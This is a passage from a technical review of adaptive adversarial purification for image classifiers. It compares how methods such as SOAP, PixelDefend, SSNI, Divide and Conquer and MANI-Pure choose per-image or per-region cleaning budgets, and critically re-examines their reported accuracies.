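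If the oracle benefits from luck, it should correct a smaller share of mistakes when there are more classes, because a changed label is then less likely to be the right one. The results fit this, as the oracle's gain over no purification equals 53 to 61 per cent of the clean mistakes on CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, and 9 to 34 per cent on CIFAR-100, which has 100. This is weak evidence because CIFAR-100 is also harder in other ways.

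With two classes, the bound can become almost meaningless, because any disagreement among the classifiers guarantees that at least one is right. *A DEEP analysis of the META-DES framework for dynamic selection* (2015) uses five simple classifiers on an artificial two-class problem. Their majority vote is right 50 per cent of the time, the same as guessing, while an oracle that picks a correct classifier whenever one exists scores 99.5 per cent. However, a selection rule trained on labelled examples reached 95.5 per cent, because it could learn which classifiers to use for which inputs. A high oracle score can therefore reflect either luck or a real opportunity to choose better.

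Luck can only raise an oracle score, so a low score is easier to interpret. The rotation loss's oracle score of 39.40 per cent under PGD is, if anything, too high, so the conclusion about direction stands. The result for the agreement loss is less clear, because some of the 10.9-point gap between its chosen and oracle budgets may be impossible to close.

### Oracles for random purifiers

Diffusion purifiers add a complication because their output varies from run to run. *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?* (Chen, 2026) examines a similar problem in choosing among language models. If ten models each have a 10 per cent chance of answering a question correctly, committing to any one of them succeeds 10 per cent of the time. But if their successes are independent, at least one model is right 65.1 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one is right can range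 from 10 to 100 per cent, depending on how their successes overlap.

The same problem affects the evidence that different images need different noise levels. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* gives the example of a dog picture that the classifier labels "frog" after purification with 100 noising steps and "dog" after 60. The purifier, DiffPure, adds random noise, so a single run at each level could give this result by chance. Showing that 60 steps are better for this picture would require comparing success rates over many runs.

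*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) reduces this bias by using separate samples for choosing and for scoring. The experiment collects 64 answers to each science question from a language model, and an oracle chooses how many to include in a majority vote. When the oracle chose using one half of the answers and was scored on the other half, its accuracy fell by 2.2 points for one model and 2.6 for another. The same method would work for a diffusion purifier, with some runs used to choose each image's noise level and others to score it. SOAP gives the same output every time, so a researcher would first have to vary its input slightly.

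### Fairer yardsticks

One fairer comparison is with the best single budget for the whole dataset. A researcher can find this budget by testing every candidate on one set of labelled images, then apply it to another set. A defender with labelled validation images and a simulated attack could do the same. If SOAP's rule cannot beat this budget, there is little reason to run 11 searches for each image.

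The only fixed budget Shi and colleagues report is zero, so their results do not show whether SOAP passes this test. On clean images, a zero budget beats the chosen one in eight of their ten combinations of dataset, network and auxiliary loss. But a zero budget fails under attack, and a fair comparison would have to use the same fixed budget for clean and attacked images.

Another test is to set ε_pfy to the distance the attack moved each image, which the researcher who runs the attack knows without using the label. Clean images then get a budget of zero. Comparing the resulting accuracy with SOAP's would show how much accuracy the defender loses by not knowing the attack size. The accuracy from this test is not an upper bound, because the best budget can be smaller or larger than the attack.

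Knowing the attack's size may not help much if the purifier changes the image in a poor direction. Croce and colleagues tested a purifier with a budget of 8/255, the same as the attacker's. Against attacks designed without accounting for the purifier, it raised the accuracy of three already robust classifiers by 3 to 9 percentage points, but the best of them still mislabelled about a third of the images.

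In *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024) studied methods that adjust a network to unlabelled test images. They warn that choosing settings with the true labels can favour methods with more settings to tune. Under four of five criteria that needed no test labels, the method that ranked second with true labels did worse than the one that ranked sixth.

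They also report two less demanding comparisons, the median result over all settings and the result of choosing with only 100 labelled test images. The median would be useful for SOAP too. If the median for ResNet-18 with the agreement loss under PGD were close to 51.42 per cent, most of the benefit would come from purifying at any reasonable budget rather than from choosing a particular one.

Cygert and colleagues also found that choosing a method's settings by the loss it minimises generally works poorly, which casts doubt on SOAP's use of one loss both to purify the image and to choose the budget. One method, TENT, adjusts the network to make its predictions more confident. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, choosing TENT's settings by confidence gave 5.32 per cent accuracy, far below the median of 54.46 per cent. Choosing them by how well predictions agreed across altered copies of an image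 gave 59.56 per cent, close to the 60.16 per cent reached with the true labels.

Choosing by confidence can fail this badly because a network that confidently gives every image the same label scores well. SOAP is less likely to collapse this way because it does not change the network and limits how far it moves each image. Still, it would be worth testing whether an auxiliary loss chooses the budget better when a different one has guided the purification.

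## Estimating how far an input has been moved from clean data

A defender can also choose the budget before purification by measuring how unusual the received image is. If attacks push images away from the classifier's training distribution, the purification needed should increase from little or none as images become more unusual. One measurement replaces SOAP's 11 searches. Some methods use this measurement only to decide whether to purify an image at a preset strength, while others use it to choose the strength.

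### Ranking an image by its probability

Song and colleagues use PixelCNN, the network behind their purifier, to test whether an image looks clean. They compute the probability of every training image and count those that are no more probable than the new image. With N training images,

p-value = (count + 1) / (N + 1)

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. If 499 of them are no more probable than the new image, its p-value is 500/50,001, or about 0.01.

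The p-values of clean images from the same source as the training data should spread evenly between 0 and 1, and those of the CIFAR-10 test images nearly do. A defender who purified only images with p-values below 0.05 would therefore purify about 5 per cent of clean images. Purifying every image lowered clean accuracy from 92 to 85 per cent. If purification affects these low-p-value images like any others, clean accuracy under this rule would be 0.95 × 92 + 0.05 × 85 = 91.65 per cent, a loss of about a third of a point instead of seven.

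Attacked images with higher p-values may reach the classifier untreated. The test works especially well against FGSM and PGD at 8/255. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner make smaller changes, which shift the p-values less.

Random noise of up to 8/255 also lowers p-values, so a low p-value doesn't prove that anyone attacked the image. The classifier still labels 87 per cent of these noisy images correctly. The test is also better at detecting changes that make an image less probable under PixelCNN than changes that make it more probable.

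### Adaptive PixelDefend

Song and colleagues describe a version of their purifier whose budget would shrink as the image's probability rises. They implemented a simpler threshold rule that gives some images a budget of zero and the rest the usual fixed budget. They write that the budget is zero if the probability is "below" the threshold, but by their reasoning it should be "above", since the purifier should leave probable images alone. They may have been thinking of bits per dimension, a measure they use elsewhere, on which probable images score low.

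They set the threshold using knowledge of the possible attacks, so, as they acknowledge, this version depends on the kind of attack. A defender could instead set it from clean images alone, by deciding what share of them to purify unnecessarily. But the defender could not tell from clean images how many attacked ones would go unpurified.

The table gives the results on CIFAR-10 for a classifier trained on FGSM examples, with attacks of 8/255.

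| Purification | Clean | PGD | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Every image | 88% | 69% | 85% | 84% |
| Images past the threshold | 90% | 70% | 81% | 80% |

Purification lowers clean accuracy by three points, and the threshold recovers two of them. Under DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, the two attacks that the likelihood test detects least well, the threshold loses four points compared with purifying every input. The classifier gets none of these attacked images right without purification, so the threshold must have let through about one in 20 of the images that purification would have repaired. Against either attack, the threshold improves overall accuracy only if attackers have altered less than a third of the inputs.

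On Fashion MNIST, accuracy under PGD at 25/255 rises from 76 per cent with the fixed rule to 84 per cent with the adaptive one. The threshold cannot explain this gain, because the classifier gets none of these images right without purification, so leaving some of them unpurified could not raise accuracy. The two runs must have differed in some other way, perhaps in the budget for the purified images.

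### Images that are too stable

Low probability is only one possible sign of an attack. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, add random noise of up to 4/255 to each colour value and find that CLIP's vector for the image moves less, as a fraction of its length, when the image has been attacked. Their explanation is that PGD has already pushed the image in the directions to which CLIP responds most strongly, and random noise contains very little of those directions. The noise has to be weak, because the vectors of attacked images move disproportionately far under stronger noise.

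If the vector moves by at least 20 per cent of its length, the image is classed as clean. Otherwise the purifier runs a "counterattack", two PGD steps that push the vector as far as possible from its starting point within a purification budget of 4/255. Xing and colleagues set the 20 per cent threshold using clean images, so choosing it required no assumption about the attack's size.

Across 16 datasets, the defence raised average robust accuracy against PGD at 1/255 from 2.70 to 39.17 per cent, while clean accuracy fell from 61.51 to 59.75 per cent. The attacker in these tests knew CLIP but not the purifier.

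The defence can lose accuracy on clean images by purifying them by mistake or by adding noise to them. The noise matters even when the rule correctly judges an image clean, because the classifier then receives the noisy copy from the test instead of the original. On CIFAR-10, random noise alone lowers clean accuracy from 85.12 to 81.18 per cent, and the full defence also scores 81.18. The threshold therefore seems to have left almost every clean image unpurified, and the loss came from the noise. A defender could avoid this loss by classifying the original in those cases.

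On ImageNet, the threshold causes the drop in clean accuracy. Noise alone lowers accuracy only from 59.69 to 59.34 per cent, but the full defence lowers it to 49.39 per cent. Many clean ImageNet images must have moved by less than 20 per cent and gone through the counterattack, so a single threshold does not suit both datasets.

The rule also does not specify how strongly to purify. Xing and colleagues increased the number of steps from two to five against a 4/255 attack. Average robust accuracy was 20.63 per cent, compared with 0.09 per cent without the defence, but clean accuracy fell to 55.99 per cent, and to 34.00 per cent on ImageNet. They say the number of steps is hard to set when the attack size is unknown, and recommend using no more than three then.

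A threshold can determine how much to clean an image if the image is checked after each round of cleaning. *Universal Adversarial Purification with DDIM Metric Loss for Stable Diffusion* (2026) purifies images for an image generator this way, repeating the process while an image's loss is above a threshold, so clean images can stop early. It evaluates the quality of the generated faces, so it does not test whether extra rounds would remove features that a classifier needs to identify the class.

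Purification can also be used to detect an attack. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that decide whether two recordings come from the same person. It flags a recording if purification changes its similarity score by more than a threshold, set so that 1 per cent of genuine recordings exceed it. With a diffusion purifier called AudioPure, this test caught 94.75 per cent of recordings under a PGD attack that ignored the purifier. A defender could keep the original of every unflagged recording, which would avoid most over-cleaning but save no computation, because the test requires purifying every recording.

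### Estimating distance from a change in the score

To decide how much to clean, a defender needs some estimate of distance. One source is the score, the gradient of the log-density, which points from an image towards more typical ones. Yoon, Hwang and Lee (2021), in *Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models*, train a network to estimate the score s(x) and purify an image by moving it repeatedly in that direction:

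x_new = x + step · s(x)

The length of the score, called the score norm, does not determine how far to move. Suppose that the data near x follow a Gaussian distribution with centre c and variance v. Then

s(x) = −(x − c) / v

A score norm of 2 can mean a distance of 8 from the centre with a variance of 4, or a distance of 0.02 with a variance of 0.01.

Yoon and colleagues tell such cases apart by measuring how quickly the score changes. They take a tiny trial step of δ · s(x), to a point x′, and compute the score again. In the Gaussian case the score shrinks by the fraction δ/v, which gives

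v ≈ δ / (1 − s(x) · s(x′) / ‖s(x)‖²)

The actual step size is then λv, with λ = 0.05 and δ = 0.00001. Multiplying the score by λv cancels the variance, so each move covers 5 per cent of the remaining distance to the centre.

In the first case, x = 8, c = 0 and v = 4. A larger δ of 0.01 keeps the numbers readable. The score is −2. The trial step leads to 7.98, where the score is −1.995. The formula gives 0.01 / (1 − 3.99/4) = 4, the correct variance. The real step size is 0.05 × 4 = 0.2, which is multiplied by the score and moves x from 8 to 7.6. Ten such moves would cover about 40 per cent of the distance to c. The purifier stops after a set number of moves, or earlier if the score norm falls below 0.001.

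Yoon and colleagues first add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to every image. They derive this figure from the typical distance between images in the dataset, so it does not depend on the image received. On CIFAR-10, the noise has an ℓ2 length of about 13.9, while an 8/255 attack has a length of at most 1.74. Because the two are nearly at right angles, the attack increases the total displacement by less than 1 per cent. The adaptive step therefore depends almost entirely on the added noise and would hardly differ between a clean and an attacked image.

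Without the added noise, the adaptive steps worked poorly, and Yoon and colleagues tuned the step sizes by hand on validation data. Reducing the standard deviation of the noise from 0.25 to 0.1 raised clean accuracy from 86.14 to 93.09 per cent, and accuracy under a gray-box PGD attack from 80.24 to 85.45 per cent.

Yoon and colleagues found the score useful for telling clean and attacked images apart, because the score norms of the two groups have different distributions. On images with ordinary corruptions such as fog and blur, a version of the purifier with detection raised average accuracy from 77.45 to 78.96 per cent, but accuracy on blurred images fell from 75.52 to 71.76 per cent.

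### A noise level for each image

*Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* uses the score norm to set the noise level t* for each image, with less typical images getting more noise. The method, SSNI, works with existing diffusion purifiers such as DiffPure.

One reason to estimate how far an input has been moved is that the best number of noising steps may differ between images. For three CIFAR-10 images, including the dog that became a frog, DiffPure's usual 100 steps were too few for one and too many for the other two. This is weak evidence, because the purifier is random and each result comes from a single run.

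Another experiment measured the score norms of one batch of images under PGD+EOT attacks ranging in size from zero to 8/255. The norm rose with the attack size. This supports using the score norm to estimate how far an image has moved, but a defender sees each image only once and does not know what its norm was before the attack.

The paper also proves that a purifier free to choose its noise level can produce every output available at a fixed level, as well as others. The same is true of a purifier that chooses its levels at random, so the proof does not support using the score norm.

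### Measuring the score without knowing the noise

A diffusion model has a different score for every noise level. At a level where the image is multiplied by √α and the noise by √(1 − α), the score is

s(x) = (√α · best guess of the clean image − x) / (1 − α)

With the usual noise schedule, 1 − α is 0.0001 at the first step and about 0.006 at the twentieth. The same gap between the image and the model's guess therefore gives a score nearly 60 times as long at the first step as at the twentieth. The defender has to pick a reference level, but the right one depends on how much the image has been disturbed, which is what they are trying to find out.

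SSNI avoids this circularity by averaging the scores over noise levels from 0 to 20 and taking the length of the average, S(x). On CIFAR-10, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 47.98 per cent with a fixed t*. It fell to 47.20 per cent when SSNI used the score at a single noise level, but rose to 48.63 per cent when SSNI used the average.

To interpret S(x), SSNI compares it with the values for 5,000 clean images from the training data. The linear version uses the smallest and largest values, S_min and S_max, among these images and the received one:

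t(x) = t* · (S(x) − S_min) / (S_max − S_min) + b

Here t* is the fixed level that the purifier would otherwise use, and b is an optional number of extra steps. A weakness of this formula is that one odd reference image can change the noise level of every input. Suppose the clean values run from 50 to 250. With t* = 100 and b = 0, an input with a value of 150 gets 50 steps. Adding one clean reference image with a value of 450 reduces this to 25 steps.

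The other version uses a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off at both ends:

t(x) = (t* + b) / (1 + exp(−(S(x) − μ) / τ))

The centre μ is the mean value for the clean reference images, and τ controls how gradually the noise level rises around μ. The table uses t* = 100 and τ = 20.

| S(x) compared with the clean mean | Steps with b = 0 | Steps with b = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 below | 12 | 15 |
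| 20 below | 27 | 35 |
| Equal | 50 | 65 |
| 20 above | 73 | 95 |
| 40 above | 88 | 115 |
| 80 above | 98 | 128 |

An image at the clean mean still gets half the usual noise, so SSNI purifies typical clean images less but doesn't skip them. With b = 0, no image can get more than 100 steps, even if it needs more. A larger bias b raises this limit but also adds noise to clean images. In one CIFAR-10 test, raising b from 0 to 30 increased robust accuracy from 55.27 to 59.18 per cent and lowered clean accuracy from 94.34 to 92.97 per cent.

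### Which errors SSNI prevents

The next table compares fixed noise levels with the sigmoid version of SSNI. The CIFAR-10 classifier is WideResNet-28-10, and the attack is adaptive PGD+EOT at 8/255, or 4/255 on ImageNet. The attack recalculates the noise level at every step but is not designed to lower the score norm.

| Purifier and dataset | Clean, fixed | Clean, SSNI | Robust, fixed | Robust, SSNI |
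|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10 | 89.71% | 93.29% | 47.98% | 48.63% |
| GDMP, CIFAR-10 | 92.45% | 94.08% | 36.72% | 40.95% |
| Lee and Kim, CIFAR-10 | 90.10% | 93.55% | 56.05% | 56.45% |
| DiffPure, ImageNet | 68.23% | 70.25% | 30.34% | 33.66% |

On CIFAR-10, SSNI mainly reduces over-cleaning of unattacked images. With DiffPure, it removes about a third of the errors on clean images but only about 1 per cent of those on attacked images. In tests on 512 images, it correctly classifies about 18 more clean images and about three more attacked images. The gain on attacked images, 0.65 percentage points, is no larger than the variation between runs.

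Robust accuracy rises by more than clean accuracy for GDMP, and also for DiffPure on ImageNet. These gains could come from less under-cleaning or less over-cleaning of attacked images, and we can't tell which from the accuracies alone.

SSNI can also lower robust accuracy. For Lee and Kim's purifier under BPDA+EOT, robust accuracy falls from 88.40 to 87.30 per cent, while clean accuracy rises by 3.45 points. SSNI would therefore still improve overall accuracy unless attackers had altered more than about three quarters of the inputs.

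The linear version does worse than the sigmoid. It improves clean accuracy by about as much in most cases, but lowers robust accuracy in all six combinations of purifier and classifier tested against the 8/255 PGD+EOT attack on CIFAR-10. For example, the robust accuracy of Lee and Kim's purifier with WideResNet-28-10 falls from 56.05 to 53.71 per cent. Extreme reference images may be part of the reason, since they cause many attacked images to receive too little noise.

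Some of SSNI's gain on clean images may come from using less noise. In the tests against ℓ2 attacks, DiffPure uses a fixed level of 75 steps instead of 100, and its clean accuracy is 91.80 per cent. Lowering the level for every image therefore achieves more than half of SSNI's clean gain. A researcher could test whether the score norm helps choose the right level for each image by shuffling SSNI's noise levels among the images, which keeps the average amount of noise the same. If accuracy did not fall, the estimates for individual images would not be improving it.

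A separate test by Bai and colleagues found no consistent benefit from adapting the level. They measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common. Lower is better. AudioPure at a fixed level had a rate of 2.90 per cent on genuine recordings and an average of 3.42 per cent under ℓ∞ PGD attacks. Adding SSNI raised these to 2.95 and 3.68 per cent. Combining SSNI with their own purifier sometimes gave the best result but was not consistently better than using one or two fixed steps.

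These results may not generalize to image classifiers. AudioPure's fixed level was a single noising step, and two or three steps already raised the error rate, which left much less room for adjustment than with 100 steps on CIFAR-10.

SSNI's extra running time also varies. It increases DiffPure's time per image by 14 per cent on CIFAR-10, from 3.93 to 4.47 seconds, and by 61 per cent on ImageNet, from 8.98 to 14.44 seconds. In Bai and colleagues' test, processing time rose about 20-fold, from 0.050 to 1.085 times the length of the recording, which made the system too slow to keep up with live speech.

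### Unusual images and hidden assumptions

The score norm depends on both the attack and how typical the image is. A clean photograph of something rare may have a score norm 40 above the clean mean. SSNI would then give it 88 steps, which risks over-cleaning it. An attack might raise the score norm of a very typical image from 40 below the mean to the mean. SSNI would then give that image 50 steps, the same as an average clean photograph, which risks under-cleaning it.

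The score norm may not even rise steadily with distance. In the earlier example, the two clean points are at −1 and +1, and the Gaussian noise has standard deviation 0.5. The table gives the score norm for an input that an attacker has moved from +1 towards −1.

| Distance moved | Score norm |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 1.86 |
| 0.67 | 2.15 |
| 0.8 | 1.86 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 |

The norm falls again after about 0.67 because the other class starts to pull the input towards it. The two pulls cancel halfway between the classes, so the most ambiguous input has the same norm as a clean one. There was no such fall in the experiment with real images, but its largest attack was 8/255, and larger attacks might behave differently.

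An appendix to the SSNI paper gives a mathematical argument that different score norms correspond to different noise levels. The argument concerns the Gaussian noise of the diffusion process and, according to a footnote, ignores how this noise interacts with an attack. The evidence linking the norm to how much cleaning an attacked image needs is therefore experimental.

Those experiments cover few attack sizes. SSNI is meant to adapt to attacks of different strengths, but the ℓ∞ accuracy tests on CIFAR-10 all use 8/255. They test whether SSNI can treat clean images and strongly attacked ones differently. Attacks of 2/255 or 4/255 would test whether it also adds a suitable amount of noise to images that have been attacked less strongly.

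SSNI also needs a value for τ. Robust accuracy under PGD+EOT at 8/255 peaked at τ = 20, so the paper adopted that value, and its main results use the same attack. Clean accuracy hardly changed with τ, so a defender with only clean images would have no basis for choosing it. The value also depends on the scale of the score norms, and another score network or dataset may need a different one.

The base level t* comes from Nie and colleagues, who tuned it assuming particular attacks. SSNI makes this choice less important for clean images. The difference in clean accuracy between the settings for ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks is 2.09 points for DiffPure and 0.66 points with SSNI. The base level still matters for strongly attacked images because it limits how much noise they can receive. With t* = 100, the sigmoid would need a bias of more than 100 to reach the roughly 200 steps that Lee and Kim found best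 for DiffPure.

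## Different amounts of cleaning for different parts of an image

*Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* chooses a noise level for each image but applies it evenly to every pixel. A purifier can also vary the strength within an image. Its budget then has a size, which is the total change or noise it applies, and a distribution, which is how it divides that total among pixels, regions or frequencies.

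An ℓ∞ limit gives little information about either. Suppose a 32 by 32 pixel image is plain grey, with every colour value at 100, except for a 4 by 4 pixel patch of stripes with values of 108 and 92. Only the stripes identify the class. The table compares two changes to this image.

| Change | Largest change to a value | Values changed | ℓ2 length | Stripes afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the whole patch to 100 | 8/255 | 48 | 0.22 | Gone |
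| Raise the whole image by 8 | 8/255 | 3,072 | 1.74 | As clear as before |

The second change is eight times as large in ℓ2 norm but destroys nothing. A purifier with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5 would rule out this harmless change and allow the harmful one.

### More noise where the classifier looks

In *Divide and Conquer*, Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2025) add strong noise to the regions that most influence the classifier and weak noise to the rest. They reason that an attack does most of its harm in the influential regions, so a purifier can add less noise elsewhere and preserve more of the image.

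To find these regions, the purifier passes the received image through the classifier once. The classifier has four blocks of layers, and each block produces a grid of activations in many channels. For each block, the method

1. combines the channels into one number per position, which is larger where the activations are stronger;
2. enlarges the grid to the size of the image;
3. applies a softmax across the positions;
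4. marks every position with a value above a threshold τ, set at about 0.8.

A pixel belongs to the mask if any of the four blocks marks it. The third step can't work exactly as the paper describes, because a softmax makes the values sum to 1. At most one position per block could then exceed 0.8, so the mask would never have more than four pixels. The software presumably rescales the values some other way.

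The purifier adds noise at a high level, t_l, to pixels inside the mask and at a lower level, t_s, to the others. It then removes the noise in two stages. From t_l down to t_s, the diffusion model restores only the masked regions and takes their surroundings from the received image, with matching noise added. Below t_s, it denoises the whole image as usual.

A region filled in this way can match the texture around it and still have the wrong content. An earlier method for filling in images corrects this by adding noise and denoising again about 20 times at every step. Pei, Lyu and colleagues replace these repetitions with one larger jump back and a single denoising step. In a test on one CIFAR-10 image, this cut the time from 64 to 7 seconds and the memory from 27.4 to 3.4 gigabytes. These reductions make it practical to test adaptive attacks on the whole purifier.

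The regions that most influence a classifier often contain the object, so the strongest noise falls where over-cleaning does the most harm. Clean accuracy reflects this harm, rising steadily as τ increases and the mask shrinks. Robust accuracy is highest at a τ of around 0.8, because a larger mask destroys too much content and a smaller one leaves too much of the attack.

### The comparison with uniform noise

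The table gives accuracies on ImageNet and on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, with robust accuracy measured under PGD+EOT.

| Purifier | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, robust | SVHN, clean | SVHN, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, t* = 0.2 | 73.96% | 40.63% | 92.57% | 35.54% |
| DiffPure, t* = 0.3 | 72.85% | 48.24% | 85.74% | 45.12% |
| DiffPure, t* = 0.4 | 61.71% | 41.67% | 73.63% | 43.55% |
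| Lee and Kim | 71.42% | 46.59% | 95.55% | 49.65% |
| *Divide and Conquer* | 74.51% | 60.06% | 90.04% | 62.50% |

Pei, Lyu and colleagues also trace one attacked image through DiffPure on a two-dimensional map of image features. With t* = 0.2, part of the attack remains and the image stays on the border between two classes. With t* = 0.4, the content changes and the image no longer moves towards its original class. Such maps distort distances, so the accuracies are better evidence. Clean accuracy on ImageNet falls by 11 points between t* = 0.3 and t* = 0.4, which can only be due to over-cleaning.

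The paper gives the ImageNet attack size as 8/255. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (Pei, Ma and colleagues, 2025), which has the same first author, lists the same baseline results under 4/255. The correct size is probably 4/255, since Nie and colleagues used it on ImageNet.

On ImageNet, the mixed noise uses t_l = 0.4 and t_s = 0.2, so every pixel receives at least as much noise as in DiffPure at 0.2, but clean accuracy is no lower than DiffPure's. Either the mask is small or something else in the method makes up for the extra noise. An appendix describes averaging the classifier's predictions over several purified copies, which could raise accuracy by itself.

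On SVHN the method's clean accuracy is 5.5 points lower than that of Lee and Kim's purifier, and its robust accuracy is 12.9 points higher. Its overall accuracy is therefore better only if attackers have altered more than 30 per cent of the inputs.

The results on CIFAR-10 are more mixed. With t_l = 0.2 and t_s = 0.05, clean accuracy is 93.16 per cent, compared with 90.16 per cent for Lee and Kim's purifier. Robust accuracy is also higher than theirs under PGD+EOT (59.38 against 55.82 per cent) and AutoAttack (80.45 against 70.47 per cent), but lower under BPDA+EOT (86.72 against 88.40 per cent).

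None of these comparisons separates the effect of where the noise is added from the effect of how much is added. With the usual schedule, the noise variance is about 0.03 at a level of 0.05, 0.10 at 0.1 and 0.34 at 0.2. On CIFAR-10, the mixed noise has the same average variance as DiffPure's at t* = 0.1 if the mask covers about 24 per cent of the image. If the mask covers less, the purifier adds less noise overall, which could explain some of the gain in clean accuracy.

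The paper doesn't compare its mask with a random one of the same area. If a random mask worked as well, the classifier's activations would be contributing nothing. The closest test leaves one of the four blocks out of the mask, which lowers robust accuracy by 0.5 to 1.8 points. That is not much more than the variation between runs, so the exact shape of the mask may not matter much.

### MANI-Pure and the frequencies of an image

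A purifier can also divide an image by frequency. The Fourier transform expresses an image as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves carry broad shapes and gradual shading, and high-frequency waves carry edges, texture and grain. Each wave has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its position).

*MANI-Pure* compares the magnitudes of clean and attacked images across frequencies and finds that they nearly match at low and middle frequencies but diverge at high ones. Several common attacks put most of their change into high frequencies, but unevenly, and the pattern varies by attack. The paper concludes that uniform noise needlessly damages low frequencies.

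There is less needless damage than this suggests. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* that Gaussian noise is spread evenly over the frequencies, while natural images are concentrated in the low ones. Added noise therefore hides fine detail long before it hides broad shapes. Pei, Ma and colleagues prove that noise disturbs every frequency more as t* rises, but in their formula the phase is disturbed least at the frequencies where the image is strongest.

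To weight the noise, MANI-Pure splits the spectrum of the received image into bands and computes the average magnitude M of each. A band's weight is

w = 1 / (M^γ + ε₀)

where ε₀ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With γ = 1.8, a band with a tenth of another's magnitude gets about 63 times its weight. An inverse Fourier transform turns the weights into a map W with one number per pixel, and the purifier multiplies the random noise at each pixel by that number.

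As written, this last step does not direct the noise to high frequencies. If the original noise values are independent and have variance 1, then after the multiplication

average power at any frequency = sum of W² over all pixels

The right side does not depend on the frequency, so every frequency receives the same amount of noise on average, even though the method varies the noise from place to place. To favour high frequencies, the method would have to apply the weights to the Fourier transform of the noise. The paper reports that its noise is statistically closer to adversarial noise than uniform noise is, but a better match in position or overall size could also produce that result.

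MANI-Pure combines this weighting with FreqPure, a method by Pei, Ma and colleagues. At each denoising step, FreqPure replaces the low-frequency magnitudes of the model's image with those of the received image, and keeps the low-frequency phases within a limit δ of the received ones. In effect, the purification budget is zero for low-frequency magnitudes, δ for low-frequency phases, and unlimited for high frequencies, which FreqPure leaves to the model.

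The next table separates the two parts, on CIFAR-10 with a CLIP classifier that has 94.73 per cent clean accuracy without purification.

| Purifier | Clean | PGD+EOT, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 86.52% | 85.55% |
| With weighted noise | 87.30% | 86.33% |
| With FreqPure | 91.77% | 90.17% |
| With both | 94.14% | 91.02% |

With 512 test images, weighted noise alone yields about four more correct classifications in each column. Adding it to FreqPure yields about 12 more on clean images and four more on attacked ones. Most of the benefit comes from limiting what the purifier may change, and redistributing the noise adds little.

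The attack was also fairly weak. *MANI-Pure* uses 10 PGD steps and averages 10 gradients, while Lee and Kim use 200 steps and 20 gradients. In the ℓ2 tests, the stated step size is 0.007, so ten steps can cover a distance of at most 0.07, although the attack is permitted 0.5. This would explain why undefended CLIP keeps 55.86 per cent accuracy under the ℓ2 PGD attack but none under AutoAttack.

On WideResNet-28-10, robust accuracy under PGD is much lower, at 61.32 per cent for MANI-Pure and 59.39 per cent for FreqPure alone. The FreqPure figure is identical to the one Pei, Ma and colleagues obtained with a 200-step attack. If the MANI-Pure figure comes from the 10-step attack in MANI-Pure's stated settings, the weaker attack could account for its whole two-point lead.

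### Whether attacks sit where these methods expect them

*Divide and Conquer* has to assume that the same pixel change does more harm inside the mask than outside it. It cannot rely on attacks being larger inside the mask, because PGD under an ℓ∞ limit tends to change pixels everywhere by the maximum amount allowed. A researcher could check the assumption by applying only the part of an attack inside the mask, then only the part outside it, and comparing the errors.

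*Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) runs this kind of test on frequencies by mixing frequency components of clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images. Middle and high frequencies cause the errors in ordinarily trained classifiers, which supports MANI-Pure, but low and middle frequencies cause them in adversarially trained classifiers.

Yin and colleagues found a similar split. PGD's changes were spread evenly over the frequencies when the target was an ordinary classifier, so they were high-frequency only by comparison with natural images. When the classifier was adversarially trained, the changes had much the same spectrum as natural images. The relevant section is headed "Adversarial examples are not strictly a high frequency phenomenon", although MANI-Pure cites this work for the claim that attacks concentrate in high frequencies. The dataset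 matters too. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, found marked differences between models trained on CIFAR-10 and on datasets derived from ImageNet.

More importantly, these measurements come from attacks that had no reason to avoid the frequencies they used. *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) lists earlier attacks that target low frequencies, including some that work against defended models. Yin and colleagues expected such attacks to be easy to find, because ordinary classifiers are vulnerable at all but the very lowest frequencies.

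*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) attacks diffusion purifiers with low-frequency changes that alter neighbouring pixels together. The attack reduced robust accuracy to about zero, even when the defence took a majority vote over several purified copies. *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) also measured 0 per cent for DiffPure under this attack, but 85 and 90 per cent for two purifiers that include a learned model of adversarial changes. Each of its three trials used only 64 images. The attack limits how different the image looks, not the change to each pixel, so its size isn't comparable with 8/255.

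FreqPure would preserve part of such an attack because it copies low-frequency magnitudes from the received image. Against *Divide and Conquer*, an attacker could concentrate on pixels outside the mask, where the noise on CIFAR-10 has a standard deviation of about 0.17, compared with 0.32 for DiffPure. The attacker may also be able to move the mask, because the purifier computes it from the attacked image.

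Adding the same amount of noise to every part of an image avoids having to guess where the attack changed it. *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models* (2025) tests this approach on ImageNet at t* = 0.15 against four kinds of attack. Purification raises accuracy from 1 to 64 per cent when the attack changes pixels, from 13 to 67 per cent when it changes only magnitudes or only phases, and from 10 to 65 per cent when it changes both. These attacks seem to have targeted the classifier alone. Purification also lowers accuracy on clean images from 77 to 70 per cent.

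### More numbers to choose

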